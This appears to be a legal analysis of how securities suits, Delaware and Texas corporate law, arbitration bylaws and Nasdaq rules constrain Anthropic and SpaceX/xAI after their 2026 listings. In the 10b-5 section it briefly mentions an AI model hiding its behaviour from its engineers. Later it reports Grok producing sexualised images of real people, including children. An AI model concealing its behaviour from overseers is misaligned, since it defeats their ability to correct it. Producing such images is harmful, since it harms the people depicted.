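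Damages per share are what the investor paid, or the offer price if that was lower, minus what the share was worth when the suit began, or the sale price if the investor had already sold. Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83. If the price had fallen to $50 by the time investors sued, the loss would be $33 a share, and total damages could reach about $32.3 billion. The underwriters' option raised the total to 1.127 billion shares, which would raise the maximum to $37.2 billion.

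Existing shareholders sold 23.6 million of those shares. Anthropic received nothing for them but could owe their buyers up to $780 million. The chipmakers and cloud companies that bought $26.0 billion of stock privately have no Section 11 claim, because the registration statement did not cover their purchases.

Investors would collect far less than the ceiling. Many people who bought at $83 sold within days at a profit. The company can also subtract any part of the fall that it proves had another cause. Suppose the original buyers still held half of the shares, and Anthropic proved that $23 of the $33 fall came from a general slump in technology stocks. The ceiling would then be about $5.6 billion. That is still very large for a US securities class action (a lawsuit that a few investors bring on behalf of everyone who suffered the same loss). Enron's investors recovered about $7.2 billion,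 which was for many years the largest settlement of this kind.

Anthropic's second day of trading was a small example of the slump argument. Its shares fell more than 9%, but Nvidia, Meta, AMD and Intel fell in the same sell-off, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Shares Plunge Over 9% After Record IPO Debut* (2026). That left Anthropic's shares at about $88, and a Section 11 suit is worth nothing while the price stays above $83, whatever the prospectus got wrong. This is probably why nobody appears to have sued over Anthropic's prospectus by early December. No suit over SpaceX's prospectus appears to have surfaced either. Investors still have time, because they can sue up to one year after they discover the error, or should have, but no later than three years after the offering.

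### Which shares count

Section 11 protects only people who can show that their own shares came from the offering. The workplace messaging company Slack went public in 2019 without selling new stock. Instead, its existing holders could sell 118 million shares registered with the SEC and 165 million exempt from registration. Fiyyaz Pirani bought 30,000 shares on the first day and 220,000 later, then sued when the price dropped, but he could not tell which kind he had bought. In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held unanimously that he had to show his shares were registered, and an appeals court later ordered the dismissal of his case.

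Most investors could not do this. Brokers keep nearly all US shares in a common pool at a central depository, so buyers can't check the history of their shares. Lock-ups usually happen to prevent the problem, because hardly anything but IPO stock trades for the first 180 days.

Anthropic made an exception to its lock-up that let staff sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026). Those shares did not come from the IPO, except for any that the selling shareholders had put into the offering. If staff sold, IPO shares and other shares were trading together from the first day.

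Even a small number of other shares mixed in with the IPO shares can defeat a claim. In *Krim v. pcOrder.com* (2005), an investor had bought when 99.85% of the shares on the market came from the IPO, but a federal appeals court refused to accept that probability as proof that the investor's own shares did. Other courts might accept such evidence, though the Slack ruling does not encourage them to.

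The early sales probably weaken Section 11 claims, more for some investors than for others. Large funds that received shares directly from the underwriters at $83 can prove where their stock came from. Someone who bought through an app at $111.50 on the first morning would lose the most if the price fell to $50, but has the weakest claim. Even with perfect records, that person could recover at most $33 of the $61.50 lost on each share. Anthropic may not have intended this, since letting employees sell some shares on the first day is an easy way to please them.

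### Fraud after the listing

Investors who can't use Section 11 can sue under Rule 10b-5. It covers anything a company tells the market at any time, but requires much more proof. Plaintiffs must have bought or sold shares, and must show a material falsehood or half-truth, an intent to deceive (or recklessness close to it), reliance on the statement, and a loss it caused.

Suppose a developer announces in February that outside testers have cleared its new model, although its executives know that the testers objected. When the objections become public in May, the shares drop from $100 to $90. Investors who bought in between and still hold their shares can claim roughly $10 a share. If they hold 300 million shares in total, the company faces a claim of about $3 billion. An investor who has held since the IPO has also lost $10 a share but gets nothing, because the lie did not lead them to buy.

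Rule 10b-5 already applied to Anthropic when it was private, but each investor had to prove that they had personally relied on the lie, which makes a class action close to impossible. Now that Anthropic is listed, courts can apply the presumption from *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the price of a widely traded share reflects what the company has said publicly. Anyone who buys at that price is treated as having relied on those statements, so one plaintiff can represent millions of investors.

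The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made these suits harder to pursue. It requires investors to set out facts that strongly suggest intent before they can demand internal documents. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court added that the inference of intent must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. In practice, plaintiffs need a leak, a former employee who will talk, or the company's own admissions. The risk reports that Anthropic publishes voluntarily would be useful to them.

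The intent requirement is hard to apply to an AI developer. Most courts ask what the person who made the statement knew. If engineers had alarming test results that the chief executive hadn't seen, his reassurances were mistaken rather than fraudulent. A model might also hide its behaviour from the engineers, an ability that Anthropic's prospectus describes, and then nobody at the company would have intended to deceive anyone. Section 11 would still apply if the error was in the prospectus, but investors would probably lose a suit over anything the company said afterwards.

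### When a safety promise can be false

Courts disregard puffery, meaning statements too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that Google printed its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the words did not bind it. Courts would probably also treat "We are committed to safety" as puffery.

Figures and descriptions of current practice expose the company to more legal risk. The coal company Massey Energy told investors that safety came first and cited an injury rate lower than its industry's. After an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people in 2010, shareholders sued, alleging that both statements were false. The judge let the case go ahead, and it settled for $265 million.

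The SEC brings cases of its own. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million, and its former chief executive Dennis Muilenburg $1 million, over statements they made after the first crash of a 737 MAX. The company had called the plane "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies" although it already knew of a problem with the flight control system involved in the crash. Neither Boeing nor Muilenburg admitted wrongdoing.

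An AI developer makes statements of both kinds. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as committing the company to host evaluators internally and as refusing to slow frontier development unless the whole industry does. Outsiders can check whether the evaluators are there. If Anthropic told investors that evaluators were working there after it had removed them, that would be a false statement of fact. Nobody could sue Anthropic for failing to slow down unilaterally, because it never said it would.

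A promise about the future is harder to sue over than a statement about the present. "We will not release a model that fails this test" is false when made only if the company doesn't mean it or is already breaking the rule. If managers make the promise sincerely and change their minds a year later, the suit fails, unless the company keeps telling investors that the old policy applies. A developer that loosens a safety policy can therefore usually protect itself by announcing the change before it acts.

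Warnings also help the defence, because judges can dismiss a claim over a forecast if specific warnings appeared near it. This is one reason risk factors are so long. The 1995 Act gives listed companies a further defence, a safe harbour for forward-looking statements. It protects a forecast that comes with meaningful warnings, and even one without them unless the speaker knew it was false. Neither defence covers statements about present facts. Congress excluded IPOs from the safe harbour, so an optimistic prediction about revenue, or about keeping AI under human control, is legally riskier in a prospectus than in a call with analysts three months later.

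These rules give companies a reason to be vague, whereas California's SB 53 pushes them to be specific. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and it bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, but investors can rely on the published frameworks. If a company secretly breaks its framework, shareholders have a specific commitment to sue over.

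### Suing the directors for not watching

Shareholders can sue directors for failing to supervise the company. They do this through a derivative suit, in which a shareholder brings the company's own claim because the directors are unlikely to sue themselves. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic's board, one share is enough if the plaintiff owned it at the time of the wrong and has kept it since. For the case to proceed, the plaintiff usually has to show that at least half of the board could not judge the claim impartially.

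*Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware decision, established that directors can be personally liable for failing to oversee the company. The judge called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. The plaintiff must show more than carelessness, either that the directors made no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to them or that they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings.

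Plaintiffs rarely got past the first stage until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The ice cream maker Blue Bell had shipped products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers. Its board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss the subject and did not require managers to report contamination. The Delaware Supreme Court held that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and let the suit proceed. The suit settled for $60 million.

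Shareholders used the same argument against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the board did not press management on it even after the first crash. A Delaware judge refused to dismiss the claim in 2021. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and the company agreed to appoint a director with safety expertise and an ombudsperson employees could take concerns to.

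Safe AI is about as central to Anthropic as safe aircraft are to Boeing, so a board that never discussed it would be in serious legal trouble. Shareholders are more likely to accuse a board of discussing safety often but doing little about it. That case is harder to win, because courts punish boards for tolerating illegality much more readily than for taking bad risks. After Russian hackers broke into the software company SolarWinds, shareholders accused its directors of neglecting cybersecurity. A Delaware court dismissed the case in 2022, partly because the directors had not let the company break any law.

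SB 53 may change that balance. A developer that violates its published framework now breaks a statute. The law also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic dangers, and to pass the reports to directors at least every quarter. Directors who receive these reports will find it hard to claim they didn't know. Anthropic's board also could not deny having seen the warning in the company's November amendment, which admitted that Anthropic had once failed to notice promptly how much its research had sped up.

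Shareholders need evidence before they sue, and Delaware lets them inspect a company's records to find it. But a 2025 amendment mostly limits them to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, so an inspection would usually miss a concern that a safety team raised only in a chat channel.

### Suing to enforce the public benefit

Unlike Boeing's directors, Anthropic's have the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation (PBC). Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law sets out who can sue to enforce it. Before a listing, plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. Once the shares trade on a national exchange, plaintiffs need only 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less.

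At Anthropic's private valuation of $965 billion in May, the 2% stake needed to sue was worth $19.3 billion. Amazon, with nearly 15%, and Google, with about 14%, easily held enough, but few others can have. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% would be $30 billion. The listing lowered the threshold to $2 million, which is 15,000 times less and equals 24,097 shares at the offer price. A charity could hold that much, as could a thousand people pooling $2,000 each. This is one of the clearest ways in which going public has made it easier to hold Anthropic to its mission.

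Such a suit would be hard to win. The same statute protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. If Anthropic's board released a model over the objections of its safety staff, after reading the staff's memo and debating it for an afternoon, a court would almost certainly let the decision stand. The plaintiffs would have a chance only if the directors had never seen the memo, or stood to gain personally in some way that other shareholders did not.

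Shareholders are also unlikely to win damages. Unless a company's charter provides otherwise, a disinterested director's failure to balance competing interests does not count as bad faith, so the usual charter clause that shields directors from damages applies. A court could declare that the board had breached its duty, block a particular transaction or send the decision back to the board, but it seems unlikely to order a company to withdraw a model. Without damages to share, the law firms that finance most shareholder litigation have little reason to take such a case.

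No Delaware court appears to have ruled against a board on this ground yet. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

The duty may matter more as a defence for directors. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk's offer was so far above what advisers thought the company was worth that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they thought him the wrong owner. A PBC's board has more freedom to refuse such a bid. But anyone can buy enough shares to meet the $2 million threshold, and directors must also weigh shareholders' returns, so a hedge fund could use the same section to argue that Anthropic spends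 too much on safety.

### How SpaceX closed most of these routes

SpaceX has no public benefit commitment that anyone could sue to enforce, and its bylaws restrict other lawsuits. A change at the SEC allowed it to adopt those restrictions.

To price an IPO, a company needs control over when its registration statement takes effect, and it normally gets this by having the SEC agree to bring the date forward. For decades, the SEC refused if the company's governing documents forced investors to take securities claims to private arbitration. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, describes a savings institution that had to drop such a clause about thirty years ago before it could sell shares.

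The SEC reversed its position on 17 September 2025 without asking for public comment. It reasoned that the Federal Arbitration Act, as the Supreme Court reads it, generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise, so the agency should consider only disclosure. It took no view on whether courts would enforce any particular clause. Nine months later, SpaceX became the first major company to use the new policy.

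SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the system. A shareholder who accused the company of fraud under Rule 10b-5 would pass through it like this:

1. The bylaws send every shareholder dispute to the Texas Business Court, a state court that began hearing cases in 2024. Federal law lets only federal courts hear 10b-5 claims, so that court can't take the case.
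2. Once a court has refused to transfer the case there, and no appeal remains, the claim goes to binding arbitration under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce.
3. If a court finally rules that it can't compel arbitration, the claim goes to the federal court in Houston.
4. If that court lacks jurisdiction, the state courts of Harris County hear it.

At every stage shareholders must sue alone and without a jury. Only SpaceX can choose to combine their cases.

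The ban on class actions is the main barrier to shareholder claims. If SpaceX's shares fell by $50, an investor with 40 of them would lose $2,000, and no lawyer would take the case. The same fall across the 555 million shares in the offering would come to almost $28 billion. SpaceX itself warned that the cost of pursuing a small claim could exceed anything the shareholder might recover. A pension fund that lost $50 million could still afford to arbitrate, but small investors, for whom SpaceX reserved a sizeable part of its IPO, have no practical remedy.

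In Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026), Mohsen Manesh, a law professor at the University of Oregon, shows how closely SpaceX's arbitration process copies a federal lawsuit. Arbitrators must apply the 1995 Act's limits on pleading and evidence-gathering, give written reasons and make no reversible error of law. Ordinary arbitration is quick and informal and allows almost no appeal, which makes it dangerous for a defendant with billions at stake. SpaceX's version removes the class action but keeps these court protections.

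SpaceX's bylaws require a shareholder to hold 3% of the company's shares to bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf. This is the highest threshold Texas law allows, and it equals about $53 billion of stock at the $1.77 trillion valuation at which SpaceX listed. An Anthropic shareholder could bring the same kind of suit with one share. Musk has often been a defendant in such cases, so the clause protects him in particular.

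A plaintiff who cleared the 3% threshold would still face Texas's rules on directors' liability. Ervine (2026), in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal*, cites the law professor Ann Lipton's point that directors and officers are immune unless the plaintiff proves fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. Blue Bell's directors had only failed to arrange to hear about contamination. In Texas, a board that had likewise failed to arrange to hear about its AI models' behaviour might well win.

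### The case for the clauses and the case against

Supporters of shareholder arbitration point to real defects in class actions. A sharp fall in a share price often brings a suit within days, whether or not anyone lied. Courts dismiss a large fraction of these suits, and companies settle many others because a trial is too risky. Lawyers take a substantial cut of the proceeds. The company or its insurers pay, so shareholders as a group are largely compensating themselves, and the executives who misled them seldom pay anything. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, promoted the new policy as part of an effort to "Make IPOs Great Again," on the theory that lower legal risk would lead more companies to go public.

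Natalia Renta argues against forced shareholder arbitration in Chief Investment Officer's *Why the SEC Should Reverse Course on Shareholder Arbitration Clauses*. She says class actions have recovered about $100 billion for investors in thirty years, and that forced arbitration would also keep corporate misconduct out of public view. More than 330 companies went public in the year after the SEC's decision, she writes, and only SpaceX adopted an arbitration clause. She concludes that companies see the clauses as bad for business.

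That last inference is a little hasty. Many of those companies may have avoided the clauses because Delaware law made them risky, or because no one wanted to be the defendant in a test case. But the figures undercut Atkins's theory, since IPOs increased in 2026 while almost no companies used the clauses meant to encourage them.

For an AI developer, Renta's point about publicity may matter more than the money. A securities suit that survives a motion to dismiss gives plaintiffs access to internal emails and test results, and some of that material reaches the public. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI put years of its founders' private correspondence on the record. Arbitration usually happens behind closed doors, so if SpaceX's bylaws succeed in requiring it, outsiders will lose one of the few ways of learning what xAI's managers knew about a dangerous model. The SEC and federal prosecutors aren't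 bound by the bylaws and can still bring cases over the same falsehoods, but they have limited staff and choose which cases to pursue.

### Whether the bylaws will hold

Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* reports lawyers' view that investors would certainly challenge the system in court. The outcome may depend on the kind of claim. Manesh explains that the Federal Arbitration Act strongly protects a ban on class actions inside an arbitration agreement, so the ban is well protected for 10b-5 claims. Section 11 claims go to the Texas Business Court instead of arbitration, and there the ban is only a term in the company's bylaws. It has to survive the Securities Act's rule that investors cannot waive the Act's protections, and ordinary objections that a contract is unfair. SpaceX's defences are therefore weakest against claims about the prospectus, which also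 require investors to prove the least.

Consumer Finance Monitor lists other open questions, including whether people who buy shares on an exchange have agreed to arbitrate. Few courts have considered a class-action ban that is separate from an arbitration requirement, and those few disagree. SpaceX's choice of Texas arbitration law is also risky. Texas allows the full judicial review that SpaceX wants, but the Federal Arbitration Act does not, and no court has decided which law would govern an arbitration award on a 10b-5 claim. The 3% threshold looks safer, since a federal judge has upheld a similar one at another Texas company.

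Enforcing its arbitration bylaws could also leave SpaceX worse off. A class settlement ends every investor's claim at once, whereas an arbitration award binds only the investor who brought the claim. Thousands of investors could file separately, so if there are more than three similar claims, the bylaws put the rest on hold until the first is over. That result gives a rough idea of what the other claims are worth, but the other investors can still pursue theirs.

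### Anthropic's position

Anthropic probably did not copy SpaceX's arbitration clause. Such a clause in the largest IPO in history would have been big news, and Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways from the S-1 do not mention one.

Delaware law would have made mandatory arbitration harder in any case. It does not let a company force arbitration of internal claims such as derivative suits, so Caremark and Section 367 cases against Anthropic's directors belong in court. The law is less settled for federal securities claims. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2025) told clients that a recent amendment requires forum clauses to leave shareholders at least one Delaware court where they can sue. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (2026) sets out the opposite reading, on the grounds that the amendment never mentions arbitration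 and that Delaware's Supreme Court has already let companies choose the court for federal claims.

If SpaceX's terms survive, other boards will be tempted to test that second reading. Most Delaware companies let their directors amend the bylaws without a shareholder vote, so a company that listed without an arbitration clause could still add one later.

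## How much do stock exchange rules bind a company that its founder controls?

SpaceX's bylaws make it hard for shareholders to sue, so rules that apply without a lawsuit matter more there than at most companies. These include Nasdaq's conditions for staying listed and requirements of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Both sets of rules work best when shareholders can replace the directors, but at SpaceX only Elon Musk can do so.

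### What Nasdaq requires

Nasdaq relies heavily on independent directors, who don't work for the company and have no other tie to it that would interfere with their judgement. The company's own board decides who qualifies, within some fixed limits. For example, an executive of a firm that does business with the company doesn't qualify if payments between the two businesses exceed $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater. Being friends with the chief executive doesn't automatically disqualify a director.

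As a controlled company, SpaceX may skip some of these rules.

| Rule for an ordinary Nasdaq company | Controlled company | SpaceX's plan at its listing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent directors form a majority of the board | May skip | Five of eight, by the board's own count |
| Only independent directors set executives' pay | May skip | Two of three committee members are independent |
| Only independent directors choose board candidates | May skip | The same committee does this |
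| Independent directors meet regularly without managers | Must comply | Must comply |
| At least three independent directors form an audit committee | Must comply | Two members, with a third due within a year |
| Independent directors review deals with insiders | Must comply | The audit committee does this |
| Shareholders vote on some large issues of new shares | Must comply | Musk can carry the vote alone |

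*Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026), a guide by the law firm Weil, confirms that controlled companies must still hold the directors' private meetings. Perkins Coie, another law firm, notes that they must also keep the audit committee. Nasdaq cannot waive the audit committee rule, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the SEC to make exchanges refuse to list any company without an independent one. The law allows a few exceptions, but none covers founder control. The committee hires and oversees the outside auditor, receives confidential complaints about the accounts, and can hire its own advisers at the company's expense.

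Newly listed companies have time to fill their audit committees. Under a schedule that Nasdaq proposed to the SEC in 2024, a company needs one member when it lists, a second within 90 days and a third within a year. SpaceX planned to list with two.

Stock exchange rules require a shareholder vote on certain issues of new stock that equal 20% or more of a company's existing shares or voting power. SpaceX had about 13.2 billion shares after its IPO, so it could issue about 2.6 billion more, worth $355 billion at the offer price, before reaching that limit. In August 2026 it completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor, an AI coding company (Verdict, 2026). Even if SpaceX had paid entirely in new stock at the offer price, the deal would have added only 3.4% to its share count.

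Nasdaq lowers the threshold for a shareholder vote to 5% when a company buys a business in which a director, officer or large shareholder has a substantial interest. Buying another Musk company could therefore require a vote when a purchase of the same size from someone else would not. But Nasdaq counts the interested shareholder's votes like any others, so Musk could approve the purchase himself. None of this applied to the xAI merger, which took place four months before the listing.

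Nasdaq's harshest penalty is to remove a company's shares from trading, which would hurt the investors its rules protect, so it gives companies time to fix problems. A company that loses an audit committee member, for example, usually has at least 180 days to find another. Nasdaq also earns fees from the companies it polices, and they can move to another exchange.

That competition helped bring unequal voting rights to American exchanges. For decades the New York Stock Exchange refused to list companies that gave some shares more votes than others. It gave way in the 1980s, when companies wanted protection from hostile takeovers and could threaten to move to another exchange. The SEC tried to restrict the practice in 1988, but a federal court ruled in 1990 that Congress had not given the agency that power.

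Since the 1990s, exchanges have let companies go public with almost any voting structure but barred them from later reducing existing shareholders' votes. But Nasdaq generally lets a company issue more shares of an existing high-vote class. At SpaceX, only Musk, his family and certain related entities can receive new Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. The charter allows the company to issue about 429 million more, and Musk already holds options on 350 million.

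### Certificates and controls

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a chief executive to certify each periodic report, and wilfully certifying a false one can bring up to 20 years in prison. Musk cannot use his votes to remove this duty, and no bylaw can send a prosecution to arbitration, so the Act's requirement probably constrains him more than any Nasdaq rule.

Section 404 of the Act deals with internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. Managers must report every year on whether the controls work, and at a large company the outside auditor must give its own opinion. Newly listed companies can wait until their second annual report, which for SpaceX will come in early 2028.

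SpaceX needs the time because it had not yet tested its controls to this standard and had already found deficiencies, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company told investors it could not rule out a material weakness, meaning a flaw serious enough to let a major error into the accounts. Investors who bought in June 2026 will have held their shares for more than a year and a half before an auditor gives an opinion on the controls.

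These controls cover money, so nobody has to certify that a developer's safety tests work, or that warnings from the people who run them reach the chief executive, unless a problem with the tests or warnings affects what the company tells investors.

### No rule asks for AI expertise

Nasdaq requires at least one member of a company's audit committee to understand finance, but no equivalent rule covers the other risks that could destroy the company. In 2022 the SEC proposed making companies disclose whether any director had cybersecurity expertise, but dropped the idea the following year. It does not require them to disclose directors' AI expertise either.

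Five of the six outside directors that SpaceX presented to investors run or helped to found investment firms (Ira Ehrenpreis, Randy Glein, Antonio Gracias, Steve Jurvetson and Luke Nosek). The sixth, Donald Harrison, is a Google executive. Nosek was on the board of the AI laboratory DeepMind before Google bought it. Jurvetson is a former engineer, and Glein began his career in aerospace. None of the six biographies mentions work on AI safety.

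Even if SpaceX had followed every Nasdaq rule, this would not have changed. Boeing had ordinary one-vote shares and a largely independent board, yet that board neglected aircraft safety before the 737 MAX crashes. Independent directors are there mainly to stop managers from enriching themselves at shareholders' expense, rather than to judge whether a product is dangerous.

### How Musk's votes add up

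Musk held 85.1% of the votes in SpaceX before the offering, according to the company's table of major shareholders as of 1 May 2026.

| Before the offering | Class A (one vote) | Class B (ten votes) | Total votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk | 0.849 billion shares | 5.569 billion shares | 56.54 billion |
| All holders, including Musk | 6.933 billion shares | 5.953 billion shares | 66.46 billion |

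Dividing 56.54 by 66.46 gives 85.1%. Both rows count the 350 million Class B shares Musk could acquire by exercising his options, because the SEC treats stock a person can acquire within 60 days as already theirs. Selling 555.6 million new Class A shares lowers the result to 84.4%.

The cover of the final prospectus, filed on 12 June, gives a lower figure of 82.4%, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026). It is lower because the cover leaves out the options and uses share counts from 31 March. The underwriters later bought their full allowance of extra shares, bringing the total sold to 638,888,888 (SpaceX, 2026). By the cover's method, that leaves Musk with 82.3%.

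The founder holds about 46% of all the shares. If every share had one vote, he would still be by far the largest shareholder and would win most shareholder votes, but a determined majority could beat him. His ten-vote shares prevent that, and they matter more as he sells stock.

When Musk sells a Class B share, it normally turns into a Class A share. He loses ten votes, the buyer gains one, and the company's total falls by nine. Suppose he first sells all his Class A shares and then *x* billion of his 5.219 billion Class B shares. With 64.42 billion votes in the company at the start, he holds exactly half when

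10 × (5.219 − *x*) = ½ × (64.42 − 9*x*)

which gives *x* = 3.63. Together with the Class A shares, he could sell about 4.48 billion shares, or 74% of his holding, and keep half of the votes. At the offer price, that stock is worth about $605 billion.

He does not fully own all the shares he would have left. In early 2026 the board gave him two awards totalling 1.302 billion restricted Class B shares, which he can vote now but will own only if the company meets set goals. Most of the shares depend on SpaceX reaching market values of up to $7.5 trillion and establishing a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people. The rest depend on market values of up to $6.565 trillion and data centres beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. The two awards carry about a fifth of all SpaceX votes, and neither has a safety condition.

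With the restricted shares included, Musk could keep half of the votes while fully owning only 284 million shares, about 2% of the company.

Musk needs even less to control the board. Class B holders, voting as a separate class, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which means five of eight. Other people hold only about 477 million Class B shares, so his restricted stock alone would outvote them. He could sell every share he fully owns and still elect most of the board. The restricted stock depends on his continued employment, but the charter makes it almost impossible for anyone else to dismiss him.

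### Who can remove Musk

At most companies the board can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, although he returned within days. At SpaceX, only holders of a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and Musk has more than 90% of those votes.

He can also remove any of the five Class B directors, with or without a reason, and name their replacements. He can do this without calling a meeting, because the charter lets holders of enough votes act by written consent. All shareholders vote together to elect the other three directors, and he has enough votes to decide those elections too.

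The SEC can ask a court to bar someone from running a listed company. After Musk posted in 2018 that he had secured funding to take Tesla private, the agency accused him of misleading investors. He settled without admitting wrongdoing, paid a $20 million penalty and gave up the Tesla chairmanship for three years. The regulator forced this on him, rather than Tesla's board, even though Tesla has ordinary shares. A regulator could do the same at SpaceX if he misled its investors.

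Musk's Class B shares carry ten votes each with no end date, and they keep those votes if he passes them to family members or certain trusts. His heirs could therefore inherit control of a frontier AI developer without ever having worked at one.

### Deals with Musk's other companies

Musk also runs Tesla, which is building its own AI. Company law normally forbids executives from taking the company's business opportunities for themselves, but SpaceX's charter waives most of that protection. If someone offers Musk a cheap supply of chips, he can direct it to Tesla or to a company he owns outright, unless the offer came to him expressly and solely as a SpaceX executive. He may also compete with SpaceX directly.

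In 2024, CNBC reported that Nvidia emails described Musk sending X and xAI a large shipment of chips that Tesla had reserved. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to install them. The same year, Tesla shareholders sued him, arguing that he should have developed xAI's business inside Tesla. SpaceX's waiver would make it very difficult for its shareholders to claim that he should have developed a Tesla business inside SpaceX.

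SpaceX and Tesla already do a lot of business with each other. xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025 and $303 million in the first four months of 2026, mostly large batteries. The two companies are also working together on Macrohard, an AI software project, and Terafab, a plan to make chips. When SpaceX filed, they had not settled the financial terms or who would own the technology.

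The largest disclosed arrangement involves Gracias, whose investment firm Valor rents computing equipment to xAI under three leases. The lease payments total $20.2 billion, guaranteed by SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries, and Valor is one of SpaceX's biggest creditors. Gracias is also one of the three people on the committee that sets executives' pay and recommends directors. The board did not classify him as independent, so he could not serve on that committee at an ordinary Nasdaq company. SpaceX can seat him because it uses the exemption for controlled companies.

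Ehrenpreis chairs that committee and counts as independent. He is also a Tesla director, and he and Gracias helped negotiate Musk's 2018 pay package there. In 2024 a Delaware judge struck the package down, finding that Ehrenpreis had known Musk for 15 years and that Gracias regularly went on holiday with Musk's family. Neither side disputed that the two men knew Musk well. The state's Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025, holding that cancelling it was the wrong remedy.

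Nasdaq's rule on reviewing insider deals does apply to SpaceX. The company's audit committee must approve or reject new transactions above $120,000 with directors, executives and large shareholders, and members with an interest in a deal cannot take part in the decision. The two initial members are Glein, whose firm invested in SpaceX, and Jurvetson, a Tesla director until 2020. They can refuse a deal, but Musk controls the vote that elects them. Texas law also makes it hard for shareholders to hold directors liable for approving a deal that involves a conflict of interest.

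Disclosure may be the more effective control. SpaceX must describe these transactions every year and state the amounts. Without the listing, outsiders would probably not know what Valor earns from xAI. Now any fund manager can compare the rent with market prices.

### How xAI lost its public benefit status

xAI once had a legal commitment of the kind that Anthropic still has. Musk incorporated it in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. CNBC found in August 2025 that the company had dropped this status by May 2024 without announcing it. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission.

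xAI was private throughout, so a listing did not cause the change. If it had been listed, it would have had to put the amendment to a shareholder vote and publish a document explaining it. Musk would have won the vote, but OpenAI's lawyers would have known about it.

SpaceX's prospectus describes the company's mission as making life multiplanetary, understanding the universe and extending "the light of consciousness to the stars." It describes Grok, xAI's model, as "truth-seeking." Investors could sue if these statements were fraudulent, but a court would probably treat them as puffery because they are so vague. They do not replace the duty that xAI's directors once had.

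### A decision about Grok

Suppose that in spring 2027 xAI's safety staff find that an unreleased version of Grok gives real help to people trying to make a dangerous virus. They ask for three months to fix it, but a competitor has just released a stronger model and Musk wants to release Grok without the delay.

The staff could go to the board, which has the legal authority to overrule a chief executive on a product release. Five directors might vote for a delay, but Musk could then replace enough of them by written consent and have the new board reverse the decision. Directors know this, so the matter would probably never reach a vote.

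Nasdaq has no rule about dangerous products, so the staff would have nothing to report to it. Their best chance inside the company is probably the audit committee, which at SpaceX oversees compliance with laws and regulations and can hire any adviser it needs. If releasing the model would break the published safety framework that California's SB 53 obliges xAI to follow, the release would fall within the committee's duties, and Glein and Jurvetson could pay an outside laboratory to test Grok. They still couldn't stop the release, but Musk would have to go ahead against written advice that prosecutors and regulators might later read.

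A shareholder who learned of all this could sell, but the bylaws and Texas law leave few other options. Putting a proposal to other shareholders and suing on the company's behalf each require a stake worth about $53 billion.

Governments have had more influence over Grok than directors have. Around the start of 2026, Grok produced sexualised images of real women, and in some cases of children, when X users asked for them. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot, regulators elsewhere opened investigations, and X restricted the feature. xAI was still private then, but listing rules would not have produced a faster response.

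Musk could also use his control to be more careful than his investors want. If he decided that Grok was too dangerous to release, or that xAI should stop training larger models for a year, no shareholder could outvote him. This is conceivable, because in March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4. But he had incorporated xAI that same month, and it was soon training such models itself.

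### What happens to dual-class companies

Founders' extra votes are common in technology. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who keeps the standard statistics on American IPOs, found that about three in ten companies that listed in 2021 had dual-class shares, as did nearly half of the technology companies. In the 1980s and 1990s, the overall share was usually around one in ten or lower. In his data, dual-class companies' returns over the first three years after listing have on average been no worse than those of other newly listed companies.

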